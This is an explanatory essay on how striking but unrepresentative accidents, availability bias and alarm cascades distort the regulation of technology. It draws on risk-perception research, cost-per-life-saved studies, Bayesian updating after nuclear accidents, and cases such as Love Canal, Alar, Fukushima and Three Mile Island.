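# How vivid but unrepresentative hazards distort the regulation of technology

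## When regulation is out of proportion to risk

Governments regulate technologies to limit the harm they do to workers, neighbours, customers and the natural world. They cannot remove every danger, and every rule takes money, prevents some uses of the technology, and sometimes causes new harm from whatever people turn to instead. Governments therefore have to judge how large a danger is and how much a society should give up to reduce it. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have argued for decades over how often that judgement is wrong. One explanation for the errors is that lawmakers and voters learn about a danger from a single striking accident, or from an easily imagined scenario, that is a poor sample of the harm the technology does.

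A hazard is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely the harm may be. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose a chemical plant has one chance in 10,000 each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Its expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. A solvent that kills one worker every two years has an expected toll of 0.5, five times as much, though few people outside the trade will ever hear of it. The plant is the more salient hazard, meaning that it draws more attention and is easier to recall. People who judge likelihood by how readily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, will probably consider the plant the greater risk.

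A hazard is legible when people without special training can recognise it, picture it and trace it to a cause. Legible hazards are usually thought to be easier to govern, and history gives that view some support. Few members of the US Congress understood railway engineering when it passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but they did not need to. Shippers could point to the rates they paid and the company that charged them, so Congress could write a rule about rates and have a commission enforce it. Before the crash of 2008, by contrast, losses on financial derivatives built up out of sight across many firms, and Congress had chosen in 2000 to leave most of the trade outside regulators' authority.

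A hazard can be easy to see and still cause only a small share of the harm. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with that of its own experts. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001), the public's top five worries included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. The experts rated none of these high and did not rank the two nuclear risks at all. Indoor air pollution and indoor radon were at the bottom of the public's list, but the experts rated both high. Radon is an odorless radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, so there is no company to blame for it.

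The psychologist Paul Slovic writes in *The Psychology of risk* that most of the EPA's budget went to hazardous waste, mainly because the public thought cleaning up abandoned dumps was so urgent. A leaking drum is a real hazard, but it is unrepresentative if its type, frequency or severity differs from most of the harm that regulators could prevent.

### Too strict, too lax, or aimed at the wrong source

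Regulation is miscalibrated when its strictness or its target does not match the risk. Regulators may be too strict, spending or forbidding more than the reduction in harm is worth, or too lax. They may also target the wrong source of risk, which is easy to overlook because the total effort can seem about right. For example, a government might spend a sensible sum on protecting people from radiation but put nearly all of it into nuclear waste sites, when most of the exposure comes from radon in basements.

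The political scientist Moshe Maor has defined both overreaction and underreaction in policy. He first described overreactions, in *Policy overreaction* (2012), as policies that are "too much" or "too soon". In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019), he defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, whether the costs and benefits are objective or perceived. In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), he defines underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to a growing risk or opportunity, or no response at all. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, he also defines it as a policy that yields a smaller net benefit than some alternative would have.

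The words "or perceived" make these definitions looser than they look. Maor accepts this and describes overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. Neither "overreaction" nor "underreaction" alone describes the error of regulating the wrong source of risk, which combines an overreaction to one hazard with an underreaction to another. An analyst who examines one rule at a time will miss this error.

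A disproportionate policy does not prove that its makers misjudged the risk. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that elected leaders may overreact on purpose to please voters, or underreact to avoid blame, and that such policies sometimes work. One of his examples is the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when the large central banks followed the old doctrine of lending freely in a panic and put effectiveness ahead of cost. Sunstein makes the related point that legislators may vote to control a risk they know is low because opposing the bill would hurt their reputation. So anyone who blames a vivid event for a bad law has to show both that the law is out of proportion to the risk and that legislators or voters misjudged the danger.

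People who review a policy afterwards can also miss an overreaction because they never look for one. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) examines the *Lancet* commission's report on Covid-19 and 25 *BMJ* articles on the British, Canadian and American responses. Their general verdict was that governments had done too little. Harm from the measures themselves, such as lost schooling, took up less than 1% of the text of the *BMJ* articles, and none of those articles weighed costs against benefits. A word count is a crude measure, and this one does not show that lockdowns were excessive. But reviewers who never compared a policy's harms with its benefits could not have detected an overreaction.

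Regulators often have to act before anyone knows the size of the risk, which makes it harder to keep regulation in proportion. The precautionary principle lets them take protective action before a danger is proven. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* contrasts the European Commission's version, which requires precautions to be proportionate, with the Wingspread Statement, a 1998 declaration by scientists and campaigners, which does not.

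In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) objects that nobody can guard against every risk at once, because precautions create hazards of their own. Banning a pesticide may make fruit more expensive, and what people eat instead may carry its own risks. Sunstein argues that when the principle seems to give clear advice, it is often because one risk is salient and the others are not. The objection is strongest against the Wingspread wording. The Commission's version already requires officials to consider a precaution's drawbacks, although they can only consider the ones they notice.

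### The price of a saved life

Economists consider a fixed budget well divided between hazards when an extra million would save the same number of lives whichever hazard the government spent it on. If the extra million would save more lives when spent on hazard A than on hazard B, the government could save more lives by moving money from B to A.

Suppose that controls on hazard A cost 10 million per life saved and controls on hazard B cost 0.5 million. Moving 50 million from A to B would lose 5 lives and save 100, a net gain of 95 lives for the same money. As officials move more money, saving another life from B costs more because the cheapest controls are already in place, and saving a life from A costs less because the least useful controls have been dropped. Moving money stops producing a net gain when the two costs are equal.

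This is a more demanding test than Maor's. If a government values a saved life at 12 million, the benefits of the controls on A exceed their costs, so the controls are not an overreaction. But the same 10 million would have saved 20 people if the government had spent it on B. How much this matters depends on whether the money can be moved. A health ministry can shift funds from one screening programme to another, but a regulator cannot take what a paper mill would have spent on filters and give it to a vaccination clinic.

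The most famous attempt to collect such prices is now three decades old, so its figures are historical. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) gathered published estimates for 587 American measures and converted them to net cost per year of life saved, a unit that gives more weight to the young, who have more years to lose. The measures ranged from those that saved more money than they cost to those that cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures and $48,000 for preventing injuries. For controls on toxic substances it was $2.8 million, almost 150 times the medical figure.

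Tammy Tengs and her co-author John Graham then calculated what dividing the money better among 185 of the measures would achieve. They concluded that the same money could save 60,200 more lives a year, or that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less a year. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder". He later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, which gave the figure political influence.

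Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, examined the studies behind the numbers. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never even proposed. The EPA had implemented 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Many of the alarming figures at the high end of the range are therefore for measures that regulators declined to adopt, often because of the cost. Tengs replied that, according to experts she and Graham had interviewed, firms might have adopted some of the controls without a rule. Heinzerling reasonably finds it implausible that companies would volunteer for expenses of that size.

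Heinzerling also objects to the researchers' omissions and to their discounting. They gave no credit for preventing nonfatal illness, damage to ecosystems, or deaths that nobody had quantified. They discounted future life-years by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counts as about an eighth of a year now. Since cancer usually appears long after exposure, this makes toxin control in particular look more expensive. People can reasonably disagree about discounting, and Tengs defended it, arguing that without it a government would always do better to bank its money and save more lives later.

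The spread in medicine and injury prevention does not depend on the unused toxin rules. According to Heinzerling, more than half of the potential gain in lives was in medicine, and less than 2% of the total could have come from rearranging the EPA's own effort. The 60,200 figure therefore does not measure deaths from misdirected environmental rules, although politicians and scholars often cited it that way. Tengs herself protested that the papers were not about the EPA.

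### Which deaths count for more

A calculation like the one for A and B treats every death as equal, and Slovic denies that this is a neutral choice. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mining became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per employee. A government that needs fuel has reason to use the first measure, while a union leader has reason to use the second. Simply counting deaths also reflects a value judgment, because it gives the same weight to people who chose a danger and profited from it as to people who did neither.

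In the surveys that Slovic describes, experts' ratings of riskiness follow expected deaths per year. Other people's ratings follow a broader set of features, especially what he calls dread risk, which combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of harms and benefits. Slovic regards these as legitimate concerns that belong in policy. A risk imposed on a child, for example, may be worse than one that an adult knowingly accepts. He also argues that preventing small accidents that frighten people may have benefits beyond the deaths avoided, because the damage from an accident such as Three Mile Island can spread through a whole industry.

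Sunstein gives priority to expected harm and thinks mistakes of fact explain much of the gap between the public and the experts. Researchers gave people in the surveys a list that included dread and consent, and asked for scores. People did not volunteer these as their reasons, so a high score for dread may simply follow from a belief that the danger is large. The rankings are also hard to explain by values. Out of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, though both are voluntary.

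He borrows an example from the scholar Howard Margolis. New York parents demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, even though experts thought the risk was small. They changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, which suggests that their demand did not come from a settled conviction about involuntary risks to children.

Sunstein proposed testing whether people's fears follow their own estimates of the number of deaths. Slovic has the stronger case on this point. He reports that lay people, when asked, give annual death tolls somewhat similar to the technical estimates, but that their ratings of risk depart from their own figures. Miscounting therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it is surely part of it, because the same research programme found systematic errors in those estimates. In 2001 Sunstein complained that nobody had worked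 out how much each cause contributes.

In practice the two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Sunstein calls experts who look only at the number of lives at stake "obtuse", and would give extra weight to dangers that are hard to avoid, that bring special suffering or that fall mainly on children. He argues that governments should respond to people's values but not to their errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that cultural worldviews pervade popular beliefs about risk, which would make values and errors hard to separate. *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's later book on the subject, extends the argument to disagreements among experts. If that is right, worldviews would still influence decisions even if they were made by experts whom politicians cannot pressure, as Sunstein recommends.

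Whether regulation is out of proportion to risk therefore depends partly on how deaths are weighted. In the earlier example, suppose each death from hazard A counts as w deaths from B because it is slow, involuntary and unfairly distributed. The price per weighted life at A is then 10/w million, which falls to B's 0.5 million only when w reaches 20. Anyone who defends the existing division on grounds of dread and consent must hold that one death from A is as bad as 20 from B. Some people may hold that, but Sunstein reports that when the EPA tried such an adjustment for arsenic, it added 7% because the exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable, enough to change the conclusion only in a close case. Uncertainty in the estimates can matter far more. Heinzerling found that the 1995 list included the same arsenic control at glass plants twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. These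 figures differ by a factor of 22, more than the 20-fold gap between A and B.

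## How a vivid event changes judged risk and produces law

Three things must happen before a striking accident produces a law out of proportion to the risk. People must raise their estimate of the danger, or become more frightened without changing that estimate. Their alarm must then spread to others who know no more than they do, and legislators must decide that a statute is the best response. Psychologists have run experiments on the first step since the 1970s, but evidence for the later steps comes mostly from case studies, which are harder to interpret.

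### Judging frequency from memory

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether letters such as K and R appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. These letters are more common in the third position, but most people chose the first because it is easier to search memory for words by their first letter.

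Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to causes of death. They formed 106 pairs from 41 causes, ranging from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease and stroke. Their subjects were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in the town. For each pair, the subjects judged which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

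People could generally tell which of two causes of death was more common when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were very large. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students believed that accidental deaths were 25 times more frequent. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed 20 times as many. They rated asthma as only slightly more deadly than botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, when the true ratio was over 900. In a few cases, they exaggerated a real difference. Road accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356 times.

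Lichtenstein and colleagues found two patterns in these errors. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and among causes of similar frequency they consistently overestimated some and underestimated others. In a further experiment, people estimated annual death tolls directly. Botulism killed about two Americans a year. People given the toll of road accidents as a reference point estimated 379 on average, while those given the toll of electrocution estimated 88. The estimates depended so heavily on the reference point that neither should be treated as a settled belief.

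The researchers thought newspapers partly explained the second pattern. In the local paper they studied, homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicides were 23% less common. Their conclusion that the news leads people to overestimate sensational deaths and underestimate quiet ones became a standard textbook illustration of the availability heuristic.

The finding that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the original researchers never tested the pattern statistically. He sorted the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones and found two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had collected both judgements and media coverage. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American data from the 1970s showed people overestimating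 them. When he combined the three data sets, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. Deaths among people's own acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

This is a real problem for the simplest account of how a vivid event distorts regulation, which is that people see an accident on television and start to believe such accidents are common. But the replications were small, with 45 and 85 people, and Pachur compared rankings, so he could have missed changes in the size of the estimates. He also accepts that the media may affect how worried people are and which problems they want governments to deal with. Most of the 41 causes are also familiar, so people can check the news about them against what has happened to friends and relatives, whereas hardly anyone knows someone who died in a reactor accident.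 News coverage may therefore affect people's estimates more when the technology is new or the accident very rare, but these experiments did not test that.

### Fear that ignores the odds

People can also overreact to a danger whose probability they know. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes how people who focus on a frightening outcome pay little attention to how likely it is. This differs from relying on availability, which can lead people to misjudge the probability.

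*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In the first, people said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people offered the same amount even when the risk was ten times as high. In the second, people said how much money they would want to accept the risk of a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked for about as much for a 1% chance of a shock as for a certain one.

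Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) describes a survey in which Sunstein asked students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk. When he described the cancer neutrally, they did offer more to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 than a risk of 1 in a million. The gap narrowed when he added that the cancer would cause a gruesome and painful death. These were survey answers, and people may be more careful with their own money.

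Some evidence comes from how Americans travelled after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Over the next three months, they flew less and drove more. Lévêque cites a calculation by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that the additional road deaths exceeded the 265 deaths on the hijacked planes. The death toll cannot show whether those drivers overestimated the danger of flying or gave no thought to the odds.

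A government can try to correct people who misjudge the probability of an accident, but if people ignore the probability, neither better statistics nor a safer technology will help much. Lévêque notes that the public may not notice when engineers cut the probability of an accident from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, even if the improvement took years and cost a great deal. Sunstein points out that neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a risk as if it did not exist when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial.

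Some technologies are more likely than others to produce this kind of fear. Besides dread, Slovic found a second factor in his surveys that he calls unknown risk. Hazards score high on it when they are new, unobservable, or poorly understood by scientists, or when their harm is delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both factors. In one of his surveys, students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

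Slovic argues that people treat an accident in a poorly understood technology as a signal of what else might go wrong, so he does not regard their reaction as mere confusion. People may learn a good deal about reactors from an accident that kills nobody, if experts had told them it would practically never happen, while they learn little about railways from one more train crash, even a deadly one.

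### How much one accident should change an estimate

A probability model can make Slovic's point exact. Suppose serious accidents happen at an unknown average rate per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). An analyst can express her belief about that rate as a gamma distribution, a curve with two parameters, a shape *a* and an exposure *b*. Its mean is *a/b*. Her belief then has the same weight as a record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years.

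She now watches the industry for another *t* reactor-years and sees one accident. If accidents happen independently and the true rate is constant, Bayes' rule tells her to add the new accident to *a* and the new experience to *b*. Her new expected rate is

(*a* + 1) / (*b* + *t*).

Two analysts might both expect one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The first has studied the technology closely, and for her *a* = 1 and *b* = 10,000. The second knows much less, and for him *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1,000. An accident happens in the next 500 reactor-years.

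- The first analyst's estimate becomes 2/10,500, or 1.9 in 10,000. It has roughly doubled.
- The second analyst's estimate becomes 1.1/1,500, or 7.3 in 10,000. It has risen about sevenfold.

Both analysts began with the same estimate, saw the same accident and followed the same rule, but the second reacted more strongly because he had less evidence for his initial estimate. In general, one accident multiplies the estimate by (1 + 1/*a*) / (1 + *t/b*), so someone with *a* = 1 can at most double it, while someone with a very small *a* may have to raise it many times over. A strong public reaction to the first serious accident in a new industry can therefore be rational.

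The same rule requires people to lower their estimates when no accident happens. If the 500 reactor-years had passed without an accident, the first analyst would have reduced her estimate by 5% and the second by a third. If the accident happened and 5,000 reactor-years without another followed, the second analyst's estimate would fall to 1.7 in 10,000. People who cite their earlier ignorance to justify great alarm after an accident should also be quick to relax as safe years accumulate. But a statute written at the height of the alarm stays as strict until somebody amends or repeals it.

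This benchmark is easy to abuse, because after any accident a person can claim to have known very little beforehand. To use it honestly, an analyst has to set *a* and *b* from what was on record before the event. The formula covers only how often accidents happen. An accident may also raise or lower people's estimates of how much damage the next one would do.

### Fukushima and the disputed baseline

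On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, calculated how much the accident should raise the estimated rate of core melts worldwide. They counted ten core-melt accidents since 1955, whether or not radiation escaped, and treated Fukushima's three meltdowns as a single accident. By then the world's reactors had operated for a total of about 14,500 reactor-years. They ran four statistical models on these data and got very different answers.

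| Model | Expected core melts per million reactor-years, before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Estimate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 617 | 667 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a gamma prior (*a* = 1, *b* = 10,000) | 407 | 439 | 1.08 |
| Rate that changes steadily over time | 10 | 32 | 3.3 |
| Recent years count for more than earlier ones | 44 | 1,950 | 44 |

The second model uses the formula above with the first analyst's prior, but the estimate rises by only 8% instead of doubling because nine core melts had already happened before Fukushima. Together with the 1 in the prior, they bring *a* to 10, so one more accident adds relatively little.

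In the fourth model, the weight of all earlier evidence shrinks by about a fifth each year. The previous core melt was in 1989, so by 2010 all past accidents together counted as only about 0.02 of an accident. With *a* that small, a single new accident multiplies the estimate by 44. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold increase, which does not match the paper's results. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) used three definitions of an accident in a journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, and again found a larger increase with this kind of model than with the classic ones.

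The authors prefer the fourth model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. Many of the same reactors run from year to year, so an accident may expose a weakness that others share. They also consider a large increase realistic. Researchers had known since the 1980s that waves higher than ten metres had struck that coast, but the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator ignored this. Other plants may also be in dangerous places with equally weak regulators.

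That argument supports a large increase in the estimated accident rate for some plants more than for all plants worldwide. If the lesson of Fukushima was that a regulator had become too close to the industry, the estimate should rise a lot for coastal plants with similar regulators and much less for inland plants with independent ones. The four models give a single rate for all plants. With only ten accidents in the data, that rate depends mainly on how quickly the analyst discounts old evidence.

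Researchers also disagree about whether reactors had been getting safer. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from earlier accidents. If they are right, Fukushima was roughly in line with the earlier record and should not have changed the estimate much. People who had believed the industry's figures had the most reason to revise their views. One American industry estimate was one core melt per 50,000 reactor-years, but the observed frequency was about one per 1,450.

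A low estimate of risk can be wrong even when people are confident in it. For Fukushima, modellers had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 2 in 100,000 a year. Yet according to Lévêque, historians have identified six such earthquakes on that coast since 869, or about one every 190 years. He is equally critical of opponents of nuclear power who count only accidents and ignore decades of engineering knowledge, and of supporters who trust the engineering models so much that no accident could change their minds.

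### How alarm spreads

Most people learn about a danger from others rather than by calculating the risk, and they notice what it is acceptable to say about it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how these two habits can turn a few people's alarm into a widespread conviction.

The first process is an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a subject adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. Economists have built simple models of this. Suppose that the residents of a town say one after another whether they think a chemical is dangerous, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two residents' hints point to danger, and they say so. The third resident's hint suggests that the chemical is safe, but she can infer the first two hints from her neighbours' answers, so she sensibly agrees with them. Everyone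 after her is in the same position, so a thousand people may say that the chemical is dangerous based on only two hints.

If the chemical is harmless, the chance that the first two hints are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If it is dangerous, the town has the same 9% chance of immediately settling on the belief that it is safe. Nobody in the example behaves irrationally, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining such a cascade can be reasonable. In real towns, people with good information of their own may hold out, and the cascade may stay within one district or group of activists.

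The second process is a reputational cascade, in which people go along with the dominant view because they want approval or fear criticism, whatever they privately believe. A councillor who doubts that the chemical is dangerous may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and a scientist may decline an interview. Their silence strengthens the first process, because people trying to learn from others hear only one side. Repeated discussion also makes the danger easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, and say that a salient event usually sets it off.

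Some people start cascades deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs and find them in business, government and campaign groups. Environmental groups draw attention to disasters such as Chernobyl when they want tighter rules, and companies that want to limit lawsuits publicise the most extravagant damages awards. An availability entrepreneur may be selfish or altruistic, and may well be right about the danger.

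The theory is plausible but difficult to test. When thousands of people become worried in the same month, they may be copying one another, or each may be reacting to the same news report. To show that a reputational cascade occurred, a researcher would need evidence that people's private opinions differed from what they said in public, and such evidence is rare. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their main examples because they believed the resulting regulation had done harm, so these cases can illustrate the mechanism but cannot show how often cascades lead to bad laws.

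### Love Canal and Alar

Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an abandoned canal where the Hooker Chemical company had buried roughly 20,000 tons of waste. In 1953 the company sold the site for one dollar to the local school board, which built a school there. In the 1970s, after heavy rain and snow, chemicals seeped into basements. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, President Jimmy Carter declared another within days, and the state began to move out the families who lived closest.

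A resident named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours and kept the story in the national news. In 1980 a small study without a proper control group reported chromosome damage in some residents. Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December Congress passed the Superfund law, which gave the EPA money and powers to clean up abandoned dumps nationwide. Superfund accounts for much of the spending on hazardous waste that Slovic attributes to public pressure.

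Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit from dropping early. In February 1989 *60 Minutes* on CBS reported, based on work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that Alar was giving children cancer. Sales of apples fell, some schools stopped serving them, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food. There had been no accident and nobody could name a victim, but parents were frightened because they could easily picture a child eating an apple.

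Kuran and Sunstein list both cases under "costly availability errors", along with the scare that followed the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. Sunstein and Zeckhauser use the same two cases as examples of probability neglect. Both explanations may be correct, but a case that fits either equally well is weak evidence for each. A regulator cannot tell from such a case whether people had overestimated the danger or had stopped thinking about the odds.

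It is also debatable how far these were errors. At Love Canal, toxic waste did leak, and residents had complained of fumes and residues for some time before officials acted. State researchers later found no increase in cancer in the area, but more low-weight births in the part where chemicals had probably drained. The EPA had already announced that it intended to end the use of Alar on food, because one of the chemical's breakdown products had caused tumours in animals. The broadcast sped up a decision that the agency was already making, and apple growers lost money in the panic.

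People can judge a hazard correctly and still go wrong by treating it as typical. Love Canal was an unusually bad site, with houses and a school right beside the waste. Congress used it as the model for dumps all over the country when it wrote Superfund, though few of those had a school on top. The case against Superfund is therefore stronger than the case against moving the families nearest Love Canal.

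Critics of the theory reply that cascades often bring neglected dangers to light. Kuran and Sunstein largely agree, writing that such campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor" and forcing debate on problems that people had long left unmentioned. Their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. The belief that smoking is dangerous is true, and it spread by much the same social means as the belief that Alar was dangerous, so the way a belief spreads doesn't show whether it is correct. Kuran and Sunstein propose reforms to shield officials from public pressure, but officials who cannot tell a false alarm from a true one may end up ignoring both.

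The informational model suggests that it is better to check whether new evidence arrives as the alarm grows. If a thousand residents have all heard about chemicals in the same basement, they are relying on one observation, not the thousand they would have if each had found chemicals in their own. A health agency can find out which has happened by asking residents what they have seen themselves, or by sampling houses whose owners have not complained.

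### From alarm to statute

Political scientists call an event such as the discovery at Love Canal a focusing event, meaning one that is sudden and harmful and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Thomas Birkland, who has done much to develop the idea, studies how such events push a problem up the political agenda. Once the problem is on the agenda, somebody still has to draft a bill, find a majority for it and defeat the interests that oppose it. Groups that had a proposal ready before the event have an advantage.

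Wiener (2014), a legal scholar who has compared crises in several countries, says that they sometimes lead to regulatory change. He suggests that the reaction depends on how surprising the event is compared with the normal level of risk, how easily people can recall it, and whether there is an identifiable victim and villain. Love Canal was surprising and easy to recall, with families as the victims and a chemical company as the villain.

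Wiener adds that a safer society may find an accident more scandalous because accidents have become so unusual. The updating formula shows why this can mislead regulators. An analyst with *a* = 1 and *b* = 100,000 expects one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. An accident in the next 500 reactor-years would almost double her estimate, as it did for the first analyst in the earlier example. But her estimate would rise by only about 1 in 100,000, compared with about 9 in 100,000 for the first analyst. The safer industry's reputation suffers more, although its accident has added far less to the expected harm.

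Legislators can act on the public's alarm without sharing it. The deliberate overreaction that Maor describes can also feed a cascade. When a legislator votes for a bill that she privately thinks unnecessary, other people may take her vote as further evidence that the danger is serious. A legislature could pass a disproportionate law in this way even if every member judged the probability of harm correctly.

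This makes it hard to infer a legislature's beliefs from its laws. Private letters and records of closed meetings are better evidence than speeches. The later history of a law may also help. Legislators who feared a hazard would probably pay for inspectors and ask what they had found, while those who mainly wanted to be seen to act might lose interest once press coverage ended. Neither test is conclusive, since a sincere legislature can run out of money.

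Disasters have long led to new laws, many of them sensible. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces this pattern to the nineteenth century, when mining accidents led to workplace safety rules in the United States and Europe, and railway accidents led governments to require safety equipment. Cholera is another of his examples. These events were as vivid as modern disasters, but they were also representative, because mines, railways and dirty water were killing large numbers of people.

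*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest comparison of modern cases, with ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some governments tightened their standards or reorganised the agencies in charge. Others required companies to disclose more, or gave them stronger financial reasons to be careful. Some took largely cosmetic steps that hid how little they had done.

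The event alone does not determine the law. A historian who starts from a famous statute and works backwards can easily miss how much outcomes vary, because there is nearly always a disaster in the years before the statute, and disasters that led to no statute are left out of the sample. Balleisen and colleagues start from the crises instead, which is a better approach, although crises large enough to attract a case study are not typical either.

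A vivid event can also leave regulation too lax. After an accident the public wants to see action, and a government can satisfy that demand with a cosmetic response, such as renaming an agency or announcing a review. If people then stop paying attention, the hazard remains without the public pressure that might have produced a useful rule.

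## Nuclear regulation before and after Three Mile Island

American engineers had a dramatic reactor accident in mind long before a serious one happened. In most power reactors, water flows past hot uranium fuel and carries the heat away to make steam. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel can melt if enough water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. In the version they studied most, one of the large pipes that feed the core suddenly breaks, and the reactor loses most of its water in under a minute.

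In early 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opened hearings on the emergency systems that would have to refill a reactor core with cooling water after a leak. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that the hearings took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Both men were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work in 1975. They write that regulators and the industry assumed a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of a loss-of-coolant accident.

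After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) found that regulators and companies had developed a "preoccupation" with large pipe breaks. They had designed plants to survive the worst possible equipment failure, and then assumed that lesser failures needed little analysis.

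A small leak differs from a large break in more than severity. A large break happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. A small leak may go on for hours, which gives operators time to intervene, but also time to misread their instruments and make things worse. Designers had treated operators as an extra safeguard that could only improve the situation.

Better information was available before the accident. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first large study of the probability of reactor accidents. It showed that small breaks in the cooling system were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. By 1979 American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the Kemeny Commission noted that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have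 been expected in that time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made no systematic use of the study in reviewing designs. In January 1979 it withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary, which critics thought too reassuring about how nuclear power compared with other dangers.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had also been a warning. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, although no pipe had broken.

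### A valve that stuck open

Three Mile Island is a nuclear station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of its second reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed. When the pressure fell, the valve failed to close, and cooling water kept escaping through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

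The emergency pumps started automatically and pushed in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the water level there stayed high while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained to worry about a completely full pressurizer, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The leak continued for over two hours. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Researchers later found that about half of the core had melted.

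The control room made the mistake easier to make. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The printer that recorded alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some of the indicators they needed were on the back of the control panel. One operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the company had done nothing.

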